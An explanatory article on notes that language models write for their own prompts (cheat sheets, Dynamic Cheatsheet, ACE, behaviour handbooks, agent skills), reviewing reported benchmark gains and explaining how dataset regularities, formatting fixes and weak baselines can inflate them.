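# Self-written notes in a language model's context: whether they can replace task knowledge, and what benchmark gains from them show

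## What are self-written notes, and what is in doubt about them?

Self-written notes are notes about a task that are written by a language model and later added to a model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. The notes may contain rules, strategies, warnings or code. Developers use them to improve a model's results without retraining it, and call them "cheat sheets", "playbooks" or "skills" depending on the method. To find out whether notes help, researchers usually test the model with and without them and report the difference as an improvement.

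Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) tested self-written notes with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*. One of their eight tasks is film recommendation. Each item names some films and asks which film in a second list is most like them. They gave the model 150 of these items, each with the right answer and a short explanation, and asked it to write a cheat sheet for the ones that were hardest for it. They then tested the model on 100 other items, with a prompt that included the sheet and two worked examples to show the answer format. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was 90.0% with the sheet, against 87.1% with eight worked examples and no sheet. The test sets contain 787 items in total, so the difference is a little over twenty more right answers.

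One of the film sheets includes advice to match the decade and genre of the films in the question. It also has a list of fifteen titles, including *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Matrix*, to choose when stuck because they are "*very* often correct". The first is reasonable advice about which films resemble each other, while the list is about this particular quiz. Both can add right answers, and the 90.0% score does not show how much each contributed.

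### Weights and context

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is given all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights during training and normally don't change them once the model is in use.

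The context is the other input to the computation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when someone samples from the model: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can use at once.

A language model with frozen weights carries nothing over from one task to the next. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call language models stateless for this reason and describe memory as a store outside the model. If a model works out a good method during one task, the method is lost unless someone saves the text and puts it back into the context later. Notes are a way of doing that. They have to be fairly short, since Anthropic reports that models recall information from their context less accurately as the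 context grows, and long prompts cost more to process. In the experiment by Honda and colleagues, a prompt with the cheat sheet averaged about 2,000 tokens, while a prompt with every worked example ran to about 42,000.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its context alone. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed it at scale with GPT-3. They placed worked examples in the context, typically between 10 and 100, and measured how well the model then did the task, with no change to its weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a simple example in which the prompt holds a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and the model translates it. Written instructions can serve the same purpose as examples. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term broadly, for a model's adaptation to whatever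 context it has, so the term also covers notes. A page of rules changes the text the model starts from but not the model itself, so its effect lasts only while the page is in the context.

The writer is the model that produces the notes, and the solver is the model that answers test items with the notes in its context. They can be different models or the same one, as in the film example, where GPT-4.1 was both.

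### Benchmarks, baselines and gains

A benchmark is a standard test for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some ability. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Each problem is a test item.

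A benchmark's items are a sample of the many that could have been written, and the way people choose them biases the sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME would be a poor guide to its performance on large, awkward numbers. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. A single percentage can estimate either, and people who quote one often don't say which they mean.

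The baseline is the score of the same solver on the same items without the notes. The gain is the score with the notes minus the baseline, in percentage points, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of ten points. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, write this compactly. Let V(S) be the solver's average score with the text S in its prompt, and V(∅) its average score with no such text. Then

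gain = V(S) − V(∅),

and the notes help only if the gain is above zero. That sounds too obvious to need a formula, but it rules out a common shortcut, which is to read the notes, find them sensible and conclude that they must be helping.

"Without the notes" doesn't specify what else is in the prompt. In the film experiment, the 87.1% is the score with eight worked examples, so the 2.9-point difference compares a cheat sheet and two examples with eight examples. The difference between a cheat sheet and an empty prompt could be larger or smaller.

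### Three rules for judging an argument

An invented task makes it easier to see what can lie behind a gain. Suppose the items are short arguments, and the solver must decide whether each is valid. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. (Real benchmarks include tasks of this sort; NIST mentions one by the name of Formal Fallacies.) To keep things simple, every argument here consists of plain statements and the words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The writer reads a hundred labelled arguments and produces three rules:

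1. Replace each plain statement with a letter and go through every combination of true and false. If some combination makes all the premises true and the conclusion false, answer "invalid". Otherwise answer "valid".
2. If the conclusion contains a statement that appears in none of the premises, answer "invalid".
3. Long arguments are usually invalid.

Rule 1 is task knowledge, meaning facts and procedures that give right answers across the whole task, including on items unlike those seen so far. For example, the argument "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" has two letters, one for "it rained" and one for "the street is wet." Each can be true or false, so there are four combinations to try. In one of them, it did not rain and the street is wet anyway, which makes both premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid. The procedure works for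 any argument of this kind, but it is laborious because the number of combinations doubles with each new letter, reaching 1,024 with ten letters. A solver can have the right rule in its context and still make mistakes applying it.

Rule 2 is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is often right but not guaranteed to be. It works because premises that never mention a statement usually leave open whether that statement is true. It fails on "It is raining; so it is raining or it is snowing", which is valid even though only the conclusion mentions snow.

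Rule 3 is a dataset regularity, a pattern that predicts answers in one collection of items and need not hold in the task as a whole. Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. But the person who wrote this collection may have made many of the invalid items by padding them with irrelevant premises, in which case length does predict the answer there.

Suppose a test has 50 long arguments, 40 of them invalid, and 50 short ones, 40 of them valid. A solver that judges by length alone scores 80 out of 100. If the same solver scored 70 without notes, rule 3 has raised its score by ten points. Now suppose another person writes 100 new arguments, and half the long ones and half the short ones are valid. Judging by length then scores 50, so if the baseline is still 70, the same note lowers the score by twenty points.

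The pattern in rule 2 comes from the task itself, while the pattern in rule 3 comes from the way somebody collected the items. Wording is a poor guide to this difference, because "usually" would fit both rules. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since the success rate of rule 2 depends on how many conclusions of the "or it is snowing" type a collection contains.

It also matters whether a rule states the conditions under which it holds. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that stored knowledge should record when it holds and where it came from, and they observe that advice about strategies is usually written as free text that includes neither. "In this collection, long arguments are usually invalid" is true, but it can mislead if "in this collection" is left out and the rest is put into a prompt for another collection.

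### What a page of notes can contain

Real notes mix all of this together, often within a few lines. A page can contain:

- Procedures. A cheat sheet that Honda and colleagues print for a pronoun task, where the solver has to work out whom "she" or "they" refers to, includes the step of putting each candidate in place of the pronoun to see which sentence makes sense.
- Facts about the task or its surroundings. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes playbooks for agents, meaning models that use tools in a loop, whose job is to improve industrial recommender systems. The playbooks list the important files, the exact command for checking a change and the output to expect from it. They also list dead ends from earlier attempts, with the cause of each, as "DO NOT" instructions.
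- Code. For the validity task, a short program could run through all the combinations of rule 1. A solver with the means to execute it would no longer slip on the tenth letter.
- Answer-format conventions. Many benchmarks mark an answer right only if it matches the expected string exactly, and Bean and colleagues warn that a strict output format can be a difficulty of its own. A reminder to end with the single word "valid" or "invalid" can raise a score with no improvement in logic.
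- Guesses about how common each answer is, such as "about two thirds of these arguments are invalid, so answer 'invalid' when in doubt".
- Stored answers. The sheet for a task about causation includes a story in which a machine shorts out when two wires touch a battery, and it gives the verdict for each wire. If that story came up in a test, a solver could copy the verdict without applying any principle.

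Procedures, facts and code in the notes can be task knowledge if they are correct. Format conventions are useful, but they concern how answers are marked. A guess about how common each answer is can be accurate for one dataset and wrong for the next, and a stored answer helps only with the same item or a very similar one.

### The two questions

The first doubt is whether notes can replace knowledge that the model lacks. A model writes notes from its weights, the material in its context, and what it works out from these. When that material includes 150 labelled items, the notes can carry information that was never in the weights, such as a test's own convention for when to answer "ambiguous". When the writer has only a description of the task, and the same model later uses the notes, they have no outside source. They might still help by stating something the model can produce on request but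 doesn't use unprompted, or by saving the result of long reasoning. It is much less clear that a model that is bad at judging arguments could write a rule that makes it good at judging them, because it would have to get the rule right and then follow it.

The other doubt is about what a higher score shows. Bringing out what a trained model can do is called capability elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of errors in both directions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). With too little elicitation, an evaluator misses abilities that the model has but does not display under default settings. But elicitation can also overfit, so that the adjustments suit the particular test items and the score overstates the model's ability. Notes can bring out an ability the model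 already has, or they can overfit to the test. On the invented test, a ten-point gain from the truth-table procedure would look the same in a table of results as a ten-point gain from the rule about long arguments.

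## How does a model write notes and reuse them, and what gains are reported?

Most methods for writing notes have three steps, which *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls rollout, extraction and consolidation. In rollout, a model attempts some items. In extraction, a model draws lessons from the attempts, and in consolidation it merges them into a text for later prompts.

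The methods differ mainly in what information the writer receives and when it stops writing. Some writers receive labels (the correct answers), and some receive execution results, such as a crashed program's error message. Others receive only the solver's attempts and must judge which ones succeeded. Offline notes stay fixed throughout the test, while the writer updates online notes after the solver answers each item, so the solver's next prompt contains the new version.

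Four methods from 2025 cover most of these combinations. They ran on models that are now well behind the best, so their scores are out of date, but researchers reran two of the methods on newer models in 2026.

### One page from 150 labelled examples

The film cheat sheet, with its list of fifteen fallback titles, came from the simplest of the four methods, which Honda and colleagues call cheat-sheet in-context learning. They give the model all the labelled examples for a task in a single request and tell it that it will later face similar questions without them. In the same request, they ask it to work out which examples it finds hardest and write a cheat sheet for those, leaving out whatever is easy and including only specific, detailed points. They then put its reply into the solver's prompt unchanged.

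GPT-4.1, which wrote the notes, saw 150 examples for each of seven tasks and 100 for the eighth, which had fewer items. It had also written the explanation accompanying each example, using the correct answer and three sample explanations as a guide. The procedure therefore had no real rollout step, because GPT-4.1 never attempted the examples to see which ones it got wrong. Instead, it read solved problems and guessed which ones it would have had trouble with, and nothing in the procedure would correct a bad guess.

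Honda and colleagues wanted a much shorter prompt to match the performance of many-shot prompting, which puts all the examples into the prompt for every question. They therefore needed tasks where the extra examples helped. To find them, they ran GPT-4.1 on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They kept a task if the full set of examples beat eight examples by more than one percentage point. Eight tasks qualified, all from BIG-Bench Hard.

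The 90.0% average covers only tasks where more examples already seemed to help this model, so it is a poor estimate of how well a cheat sheet would work on a randomly chosen task. A task could also have passed the loose selection threshold by luck, because the selection relied on single runs, and on five of the eight tasks the score of the eight-example prompt has a standard deviation of more than a point between identical runs.

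Many-shot prompting scored 91.0%, one point above the cheat sheet and 3.9 points above eight examples. The sheet gave about three quarters of the full set's gain over eight examples, with a twentieth of the tokens. For one task, the input for the whole test cost $1.20 with 150 examples and 6.5 cents with the sheet. Another cheap way to use a large collection is to look up the eight examples most similar to each question. This scored between 86.9% and 89.1%, depending on the similarity measure, so the sheet beat the best lookup method by less than a point.

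In the pronoun task, GPT-4.1 missed a convention in the labels it was given. The dataset counts many pronouns as ambiguous even where common sense favours one reading, such as a meeting with a director at "their office". GPT-4.1 had 150 labelled examples but still wrote a sheet that encouraged the use of world knowledge. Honda and colleagues replaced that advice by hand with an instruction to ignore common sense, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

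On the mathematics and science benchmarks, GPT-4.1's cheat sheets brought no improvement over eight examples. Honda and colleagues suggest that the model already had the general knowledge these benchmarks require. They describe BIG-Bench Hard as "more oriented toward pattern recognition within datasets". If they are right, the method works best when a dataset has its own patterns to write down, but gains on such datasets are also the hardest to interpret.

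### Notes that grow during the test

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, did without labels and without a separate writing stage. Their notes start empty and grow as the model works through the test. Let xᵢ be the i-th question, Mᵢ the notes at that point and yᵢ the solver's answer. Each round has two steps:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The generator (Gen) answers the question with the current notes in its prompt. The curator (Cur) then reads the question, the answer and the old notes, and writes a complete new version of the notes. It isn't told whether the answer was right. It is supposed to add methods that look correct and general, fix or remove entries that look wrong, and keep the notes short. In the experiments, the generator and curator are the same model with different instructions.

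In a second version, the curator updates the notes before the solver answers, so the notes can adapt to the current question. The system first looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and the curator uses these and the new question to update the notes. Suzgun and colleagues call this version "retrieval and synthesis" and the basic one "cumulative".

They compared both with four baselines. Two put earlier questions and answers into the prompt unedited, either all of them or only the most similar ones. The other two, a minimal prompt and an empty-notes prompt, include nothing from earlier questions, and the choice between them makes a large difference. The minimal prompt asks for an answer in a certain format and little else. The empty-notes prompt is the method's own prompt with "(empty cheatsheet)" in place of the notes. It tells the model to plan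 its solution, explain its steps and, where computation would help, write Python code for the system to run. Only a comparison with the empty-notes prompt isolates what the notes contribute, but the best-known figures for the method use the minimal prompt as the baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of items after each task.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: minimal | empty notes | cumulative | retrieval | GPT-4o: minimal | empty notes | cumulative | retrieval |
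|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 6.7 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 (133) | 6.7 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| Game of 24 (100) | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Equation balancing (250) | 44.8 | 56.4 | 100 | 97.8 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
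| GPQA Diamond (198) | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering (250) | 61.2 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro physics (250) | 74.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 82.0 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

The best-known result is GPT-4o's rise from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24. Each puzzle gives four numbers, and the player must use each of them once, with ordinary arithmetic, to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Solving a puzzle by hand takes trial and error, and GPT-4o usually failed. A program can try every possible expression, because there are at most 7,680 (24 orders for the numbers × 64 choices of operations × 5 ways to place the brackets). Early in the run of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote such a program in Python. The curator saved it in the notes, and GPT-4o reused more or less the same program on each later puzzle.

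The saved program is task knowledge, since it works on any Game of 24 puzzle. But GPT-4o wrote it unaided, so the notes contained nothing the model couldn't produce itself. With empty notes, it scored 19%, even though it had the same Python interpreter and the same encouragement to use it. The notes made GPT-4o use the method consistently after finding it once. The 99% score doesn't measure GPT-4o's arithmetic, because the interpreter did the calculations.

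With the same set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14%. It kept working the puzzles out by hand, so it never had a program to save. On the equation-balancing task, which asks for the missing operators in lines like "1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6", both models saved a program and reached about 100%, but GPT-4o had already risen from 50% to 88% with the instructions and no notes.

The gains on AIME, a school mathematics exam, also shrink when the effect of the longer prompt is subtracted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the 133 questions from 2020 to 2024 rose from 6.7% to 40.6%. Of those 33.9 points, 23.4 came from the longer prompt with empty notes and 10.5 from the notes. On the same questions, the notes raised GPT-4o's score by 0.7 points in the retrieval version and lowered it by 3.8 in the cumulative one. The 2024 exam has 30 questions, so Claude's rise from 36.7% to 50.0% on it amounts to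 four more correct answers.

On science questions, where no program computes the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond with retrieval, about 17 more questions, and 6.4 points on the physics section of MMLU-Pro, a professional-level multiple-choice test. Its notes for the physics and engineering questions contained short reference guides to the relevant principles. GPT-4o gained almost nothing on GPQA, and its engineering score fell from 51.6% to 44.0% with cumulative notes. Suzgun and colleagues think that gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge made its notes less reliable. This is plausible because the method uses no labels, so when the model gets an answer wrong and cannot tell, the wrong method goes into the notes and reappears in later prompts. They give a similar explanation for the weak results of smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, which did worse on AIME 2024 with notes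 than with the minimal prompt.

A score from online notes also averages over questions answered with different amounts of help. The model answers the first question with no notes and the last with notes from all the earlier ones, so the score depends on the order of the questions and how similar they are. Suzgun and colleagues found that the method works best when the test questions share a structure, and the Game of 24 is a very uniform test. The conference version of *Dynamic Cheatsheet* came out in March 2026, but the scores in the table are only of historical interest because they come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are models from 2024.

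### Context collapse and itemised notes

Dynamic Cheatsheet can lose notes in its second step, because the curator rewrites all of them after every question and may leave some out. Suzgun and colleagues saw models write a remark that the previous content was preserved, without copying it.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of a model losing its notes while rewriting them. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email, music and payments. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes. They call this context collapse. One case study does not show how often collapse happens, but the cause is general. A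 model that has to reproduce a long text tends to summarise it, and there is no other copy of the notes.

Their own method, known as ACE, never asks a model to write out the whole text. The notes are a "playbook" of separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a short piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters for how often it seemed helpful or harmful. Each round goes as follows:

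1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and points out which bullets helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, works out what went wrong and formulates a lesson. It can revise the lesson over several rounds.
3. The curator turns the lesson into a small number of new bullets.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, adds the bullets, updates the counters and merges bullets that mean nearly the same thing.

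Zhang, Hu and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three roles so that a stronger writer could not pass its knowledge to a weaker solver. For offline notes, the system goes through the training tasks up to five times and then takes the test with the finished playbook. For online notes, it starts directly on the test and updates the playbook after each item.

The playbook they print for AppWorld has a code snippet for collecting the artists of each song and a list of things to try when a login fails. It also has a rule for payments between people who know each other, which is to always "resolve identities from the correct source app", meaning the phone's contacts. The model may not have discovered this rule itself. The reflector's instructions for AppWorld include a worked example in which an agent fails to identify some roommates, and it ends with the same lesson in almost the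 same words. Notes that a model writes can therefore contain advice that people put in the writing prompt, and the finished playbook doesn't show which bullets came from there.

The next table shows the results with and without labels. The AppWorld figure is the average of four completion scores. In FiNER, the model tags items in companies' financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it extracts values from such reports and calculates with them.

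| Notes | Labels? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline | no | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, online | yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, online | no | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | yes | – | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

Without labels, the offline gain on AppWorld falls only from 17.0 points to 14.8. The reflector still gets feedback there, because it sees whether the code ran and what the apps returned. On FiNER a wrong tag causes no error message, so a reflector without labels has little feedback to use. The offline gain there shrinks from 7.6 points to 0.4, and the online notes lower the score to 3.4 points below the baseline. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the quality of the feedback, and that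 misleading signals can pollute the notes.

Formula fits this account less well, because the offline notes gain 15.5 points there without labels. Some of that gain could come from formatting. Scoring requires an exact match with the right answer, and a model can learn to write its numbers consistently without knowing which ones are correct.

Access to training tasks explains only part of the offline gain on AppWorld. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 46.0 with the same tasks as worked examples in its prompt, and 46.4 with instructions from GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tests the versions. Without ACE's reflector and repeated passes, the playbook still raised the average to 55.1, which is 12.7 of the 17.0 points gained with the full method. The paper also reports a higher online average of 59.5, but the playbook in that run had already been trained offline.

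### Named steps from past reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and it often derives the same formula in one problem after another. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tried to save that effort by storing such steps as "behaviours", each with a name and an instruction. For example, the instruction for "systematic_counting" is to count possibilities digit by digit, without overlap, to avoid missing cases or counting them twice.

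The writer extracts behaviours with three prompts. In the first, it solves a problem. In the second, it reviews its solution, checking whether the answer and reasoning are sound and considering which behaviours would have shortened the work or prevented a mistake. In the third, it turns the review into a list of behaviour names and instructions, which go into a "handbook". The writer sees no labels. Didolkar and colleagues used all the solutions for the handbook, including the wrong ones, and relied on the writer to notice errors during its review.

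The writer was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. From 1,000 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven topics, it wrote 785 behaviours. For each MATH test question, the solver's prompt contained the behaviours from that question's topic. For AIME, the writer solved the 60 questions from 2022 and 2023 sixteen times each and produced 1,457 behaviours, about 24 per question. The system looked up the 40 most relevant behaviours for each question in the 2024 and 2025 exams. All of these notes were written offline, without using the test questions.

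One of the printed solutions shows the notes in use. The problem is to find the probability that two dice have a product divisible by 5, which requires at least one 5. Of the 36 outcomes, 6 have a 5 on the first die and 6 have a 5 on the second. The model writes that it may be counting the double five twice and invokes the behaviour "inclusion_exclusion", an instruction to subtract the overlap, which leaves 11 outcomes. Any model that does well on MATH has already learned this rule, and the handbook prompts it to use the rule at the right moment.

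In the main result, the same 70-billion-parameter model and a second solver, Qwen3-32B, wrote up to 46% fewer tokens with the handbook, while their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The prompts were longer, but language models process input faster than they generate output, and input usually costs less per token. So the handbook helped mostly by shortening the models' solutions to problems they could often solve without it.

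Didolkar and colleagues also report up to 10% higher accuracy in a different experiment, on "self-improvement". The model made sixteen short attempts at a question from AIME 2024, wrote behaviours from them and then tried the same question again. In the comparison condition, the model criticised and revised one earlier attempt. The notes therefore drew on sixteen attempts at the test question, while the comparison used only one. The runs with notes also produced more tokens. The result may well show that lessons from many attempts are more useful than one flawed attempt, but it is little evidence about whether notes help with new questions.

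A third experiment used solutions written with the handbook to train other models. The training changed those models' weights, and they then worked without any notes in their prompts.

### Reruns on newer models

The 2026 reruns of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet produced much less even results than the original tests. In October, Pham and colleagues tested both methods with three open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. Besides AppWorld, they used WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product from a description, and ALFWorld, where it does household chores in a text-based simulation. They had each method write its playbook three times, each time with the training tasks in a different order.

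On average, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised task success from 53.8 to 61.3, while ACE lowered it from 54.4 to 51.2. Individual results varied widely around both averages. Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.9 on ALFWorld without notes and 97.5 with its first ACE playbook. On AppWorld, it scored 78.4 without notes and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three playbooks produced by the same procedure. In these three runs, the reflector received the result of every unit test, each a separate check on whether the task was done properly. When it received only the task's overall pass or fail result, scores with the playbooks averaged 19.2.

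Pham and colleagues traced part of that damage to a rule about how to finish a task. Every AppWorld task ends with a call that reports completion, which should include an answer only if the task requires one. One playbook contained a rule to always include a non-empty answer. With rules like this in the prompt, Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that required none, compared with 37.5% without them. The reflector had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. ACE's counters are flawed because the reflector is shown attempts in which the agent followed a rule but has no attempts without the rule for comparison. When the reflector was shown which unit tests had failed, it did not write the rule.

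Because scores differ this much between repetitions, a single playbook's score is weak evidence about the method that wrote it. The baseline without notes has also risen. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 needed an ACE playbook to complete 76.2% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 78.4% without notes, although the two set-ups may differ in their details.

In November 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues published their comparison of ACE and two similar methods on five datasets, using three models of around 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Ministral-3-8B). They kept the validation set, used to choose among versions of the notes, separate from the test set. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, ACE raised Qwen3-8B's validation score by more than twenty points and its test score by 0.6.

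ACE scored higher than its own starting prompt in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset and lower in seven, with changes ranging from +4.7 to −7.3 points. The starting prompt could itself lower accuracy. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B scored 63.8% with ACE and 83.2% with a bare instruction to solve the problem step by step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the best of the three methods for each combination beat the best simple prompt by a statistically significant margin in five of the fifteen.

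Some of the gains that Zhang, Xu and colleagues did find came from changes in the form of the answers. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, Ministral-3-8B tended to give wordy replies, which were marked wrong under the exact-match rule even when they contained the right answer. Its score went up when the notes included an instruction to be brief. On the MATH problems, Gemma-4-E4B often didn't put its final answer in the required box until the notes included a reminder to do so. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the final answers before marking, the gains on these tasks became much smaller.

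They also found larger gains where a model's failures were similar to one another, with a correlation of −0.5 between the variety of failures and the gain. For ACE alone, the relationship was not statistically significant. The least varied dataset was MiddleMatch, in which every question gives a list of names and asks which one stands between two others. The Game of 24 result fits the same pattern. If one fix works for every item, the writer needs to find it only once, but unrelated mistakes each need a separate lesson.

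Itemised notes can also grow too long. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes a run of ACE on FiNER with the newer MiniMax M2.1 as reflector and curator. ACE scored lower with this model writing the notes, and training stopped in the third pass because the playbook no longer fitted in the context window.

These results don't show how the methods would perform with the strongest models of late 2026. The reruns used open-weight models, many of them small, and Pham and colleagues say that larger and proprietary models remain to be tested. A stronger model might judge its own attempts better, but it would also start from a higher baseline, with fewer mistakes for the notes to prevent.

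The table sets out the four methods with the results from their original experiments.

| Method | Writer and solver | What the writer sees | Offline or online | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat-sheet in-context learning (Honda and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 as both | Labelled examples with explanations | Offline | Average over eight selected tasks: 90.0%, against 87.1% with eight examples and 91.0% with all examples |
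| Dynamic Cheatsheet (Suzgun and colleagues) | One model as both, mainly GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The solver's own answers, no labels | Online | Game of 24, GPT-4o: 99%, against 19% with empty notes and 10% with a minimal prompt |
| ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles | The solver's attempts and any execution results, with or without labels | Either | AppWorld, offline: 59.4 with labels and 57.2 without, against 42.4 with no notes |
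| Metacognitive Reuse (Didolkar and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as writer; the same model or Qwen3-32B as solver | Its own solutions, right and wrong, no labels | Offline | MATH and AIME: up to 46% fewer tokens at similar or higher accuracy |

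## Can a model write down task knowledge that it lacks?

Some of the notes in these experiments came from the model alone, like the Game of 24 program that GPT-4o wrote and kept reusing. Others drew on labelled examples, error messages or advice that researchers put in the note-writing prompt. The source matters because a result in information theory limits what notes can contain when the writer has only its weights and a description of the task. This limit is severe for some tasks but has almost no effect on others.

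### A limit on notes without feedback

Suppose a model writes notes from a task description, with no labelled examples and no way to check its answers. Let K be everything it has to work from, meaning its weights and the description. Let A be the right answers to the test items and N the finished notes. The model computes N from K, perhaps with some random choices of wording, so A can influence N only through K. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

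A → K → N, therefore I(A; N) ≤ I(A; K).

Here I(A; N) is the mutual information between the answers and the notes, the number of bits by which the notes reduce an ideal reader's uncertainty about the answers. The notes cannot contain more information about the answers than the weights and the description do, however much the model rewrites or reflects on them. An ideal reader who already had K would learn nothing about the answers from N.

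Suppose the invented test of arguments is changed so that solvers must answer "1" or "0", the description omits which of them means "valid", and the test's designer chose by tossing a coin. A writer can put down "use 1 for valid", but the rule will be right on half of all such tests, so over many of them it will lower scores as much as it raises them. A single labelled example would show which answer means "valid". The pronoun task that Honda and colleagues used has a convention of this kind for when to answer "ambiguous".

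However, the ideal reader has unlimited time to think, and a language model does not. In the rest of the invented test, the definition of validity determines every answer. A model that has the definition has all the information it needs, but still gets arguments wrong because it skips a combination or doesn't think to list the combinations. The inequality does not rule out notes that fix this, because notes can raise accuracy by recalling a known method or saving repeated work, without adding any information in the technical sense.

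So the limit matters little in logic and mathematics, where the question usually determines the answer, but it matters a lot where the answer depends on somebody's convention, a private document or an event after the model's training. It is only an upper limit, because a solver can follow a wrong note and do worse than with no notes.

Feedback adds to K. Labels for 150 yes-or-no items contain up to 150 bits about what the labeller counts as right. A program's error message, a search result or an examiner's mark can also contain information that the weights lack. An unmarked attempt cannot, because the model produced it from the weights and the question. Seeing many questions shows the writer which topics and formats come up, which can help it decide what to write down.

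A writer stronger than the solver can also supply knowledge the solver lacks, as a textbook can. The hard case is a model that writes notes for itself without feedback. Researchers have tested this case most directly with agent skills.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

An agent skill is a folder of notes for one type of job. It contains a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent reads a short description of each available skill and opens those that seem relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills and built a benchmark to measure how much skills help agents.

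*SkillsBench* gives agents professional tasks, such as finding flood-risk stations in river data, each in a sealed computing environment with fixed tests that decide whether the agent has passed. The agent attempts each task without skills, with "curated" skills that contributors took from public repositories or wrote from their own expertise, and with skills it writes itself. The February 2026 version had 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and agent software. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, but self-written skills did not raise it.

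A later version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Curated skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of the combinations, and all three scored below the baseline.

| Agent software and model | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Curated skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
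| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

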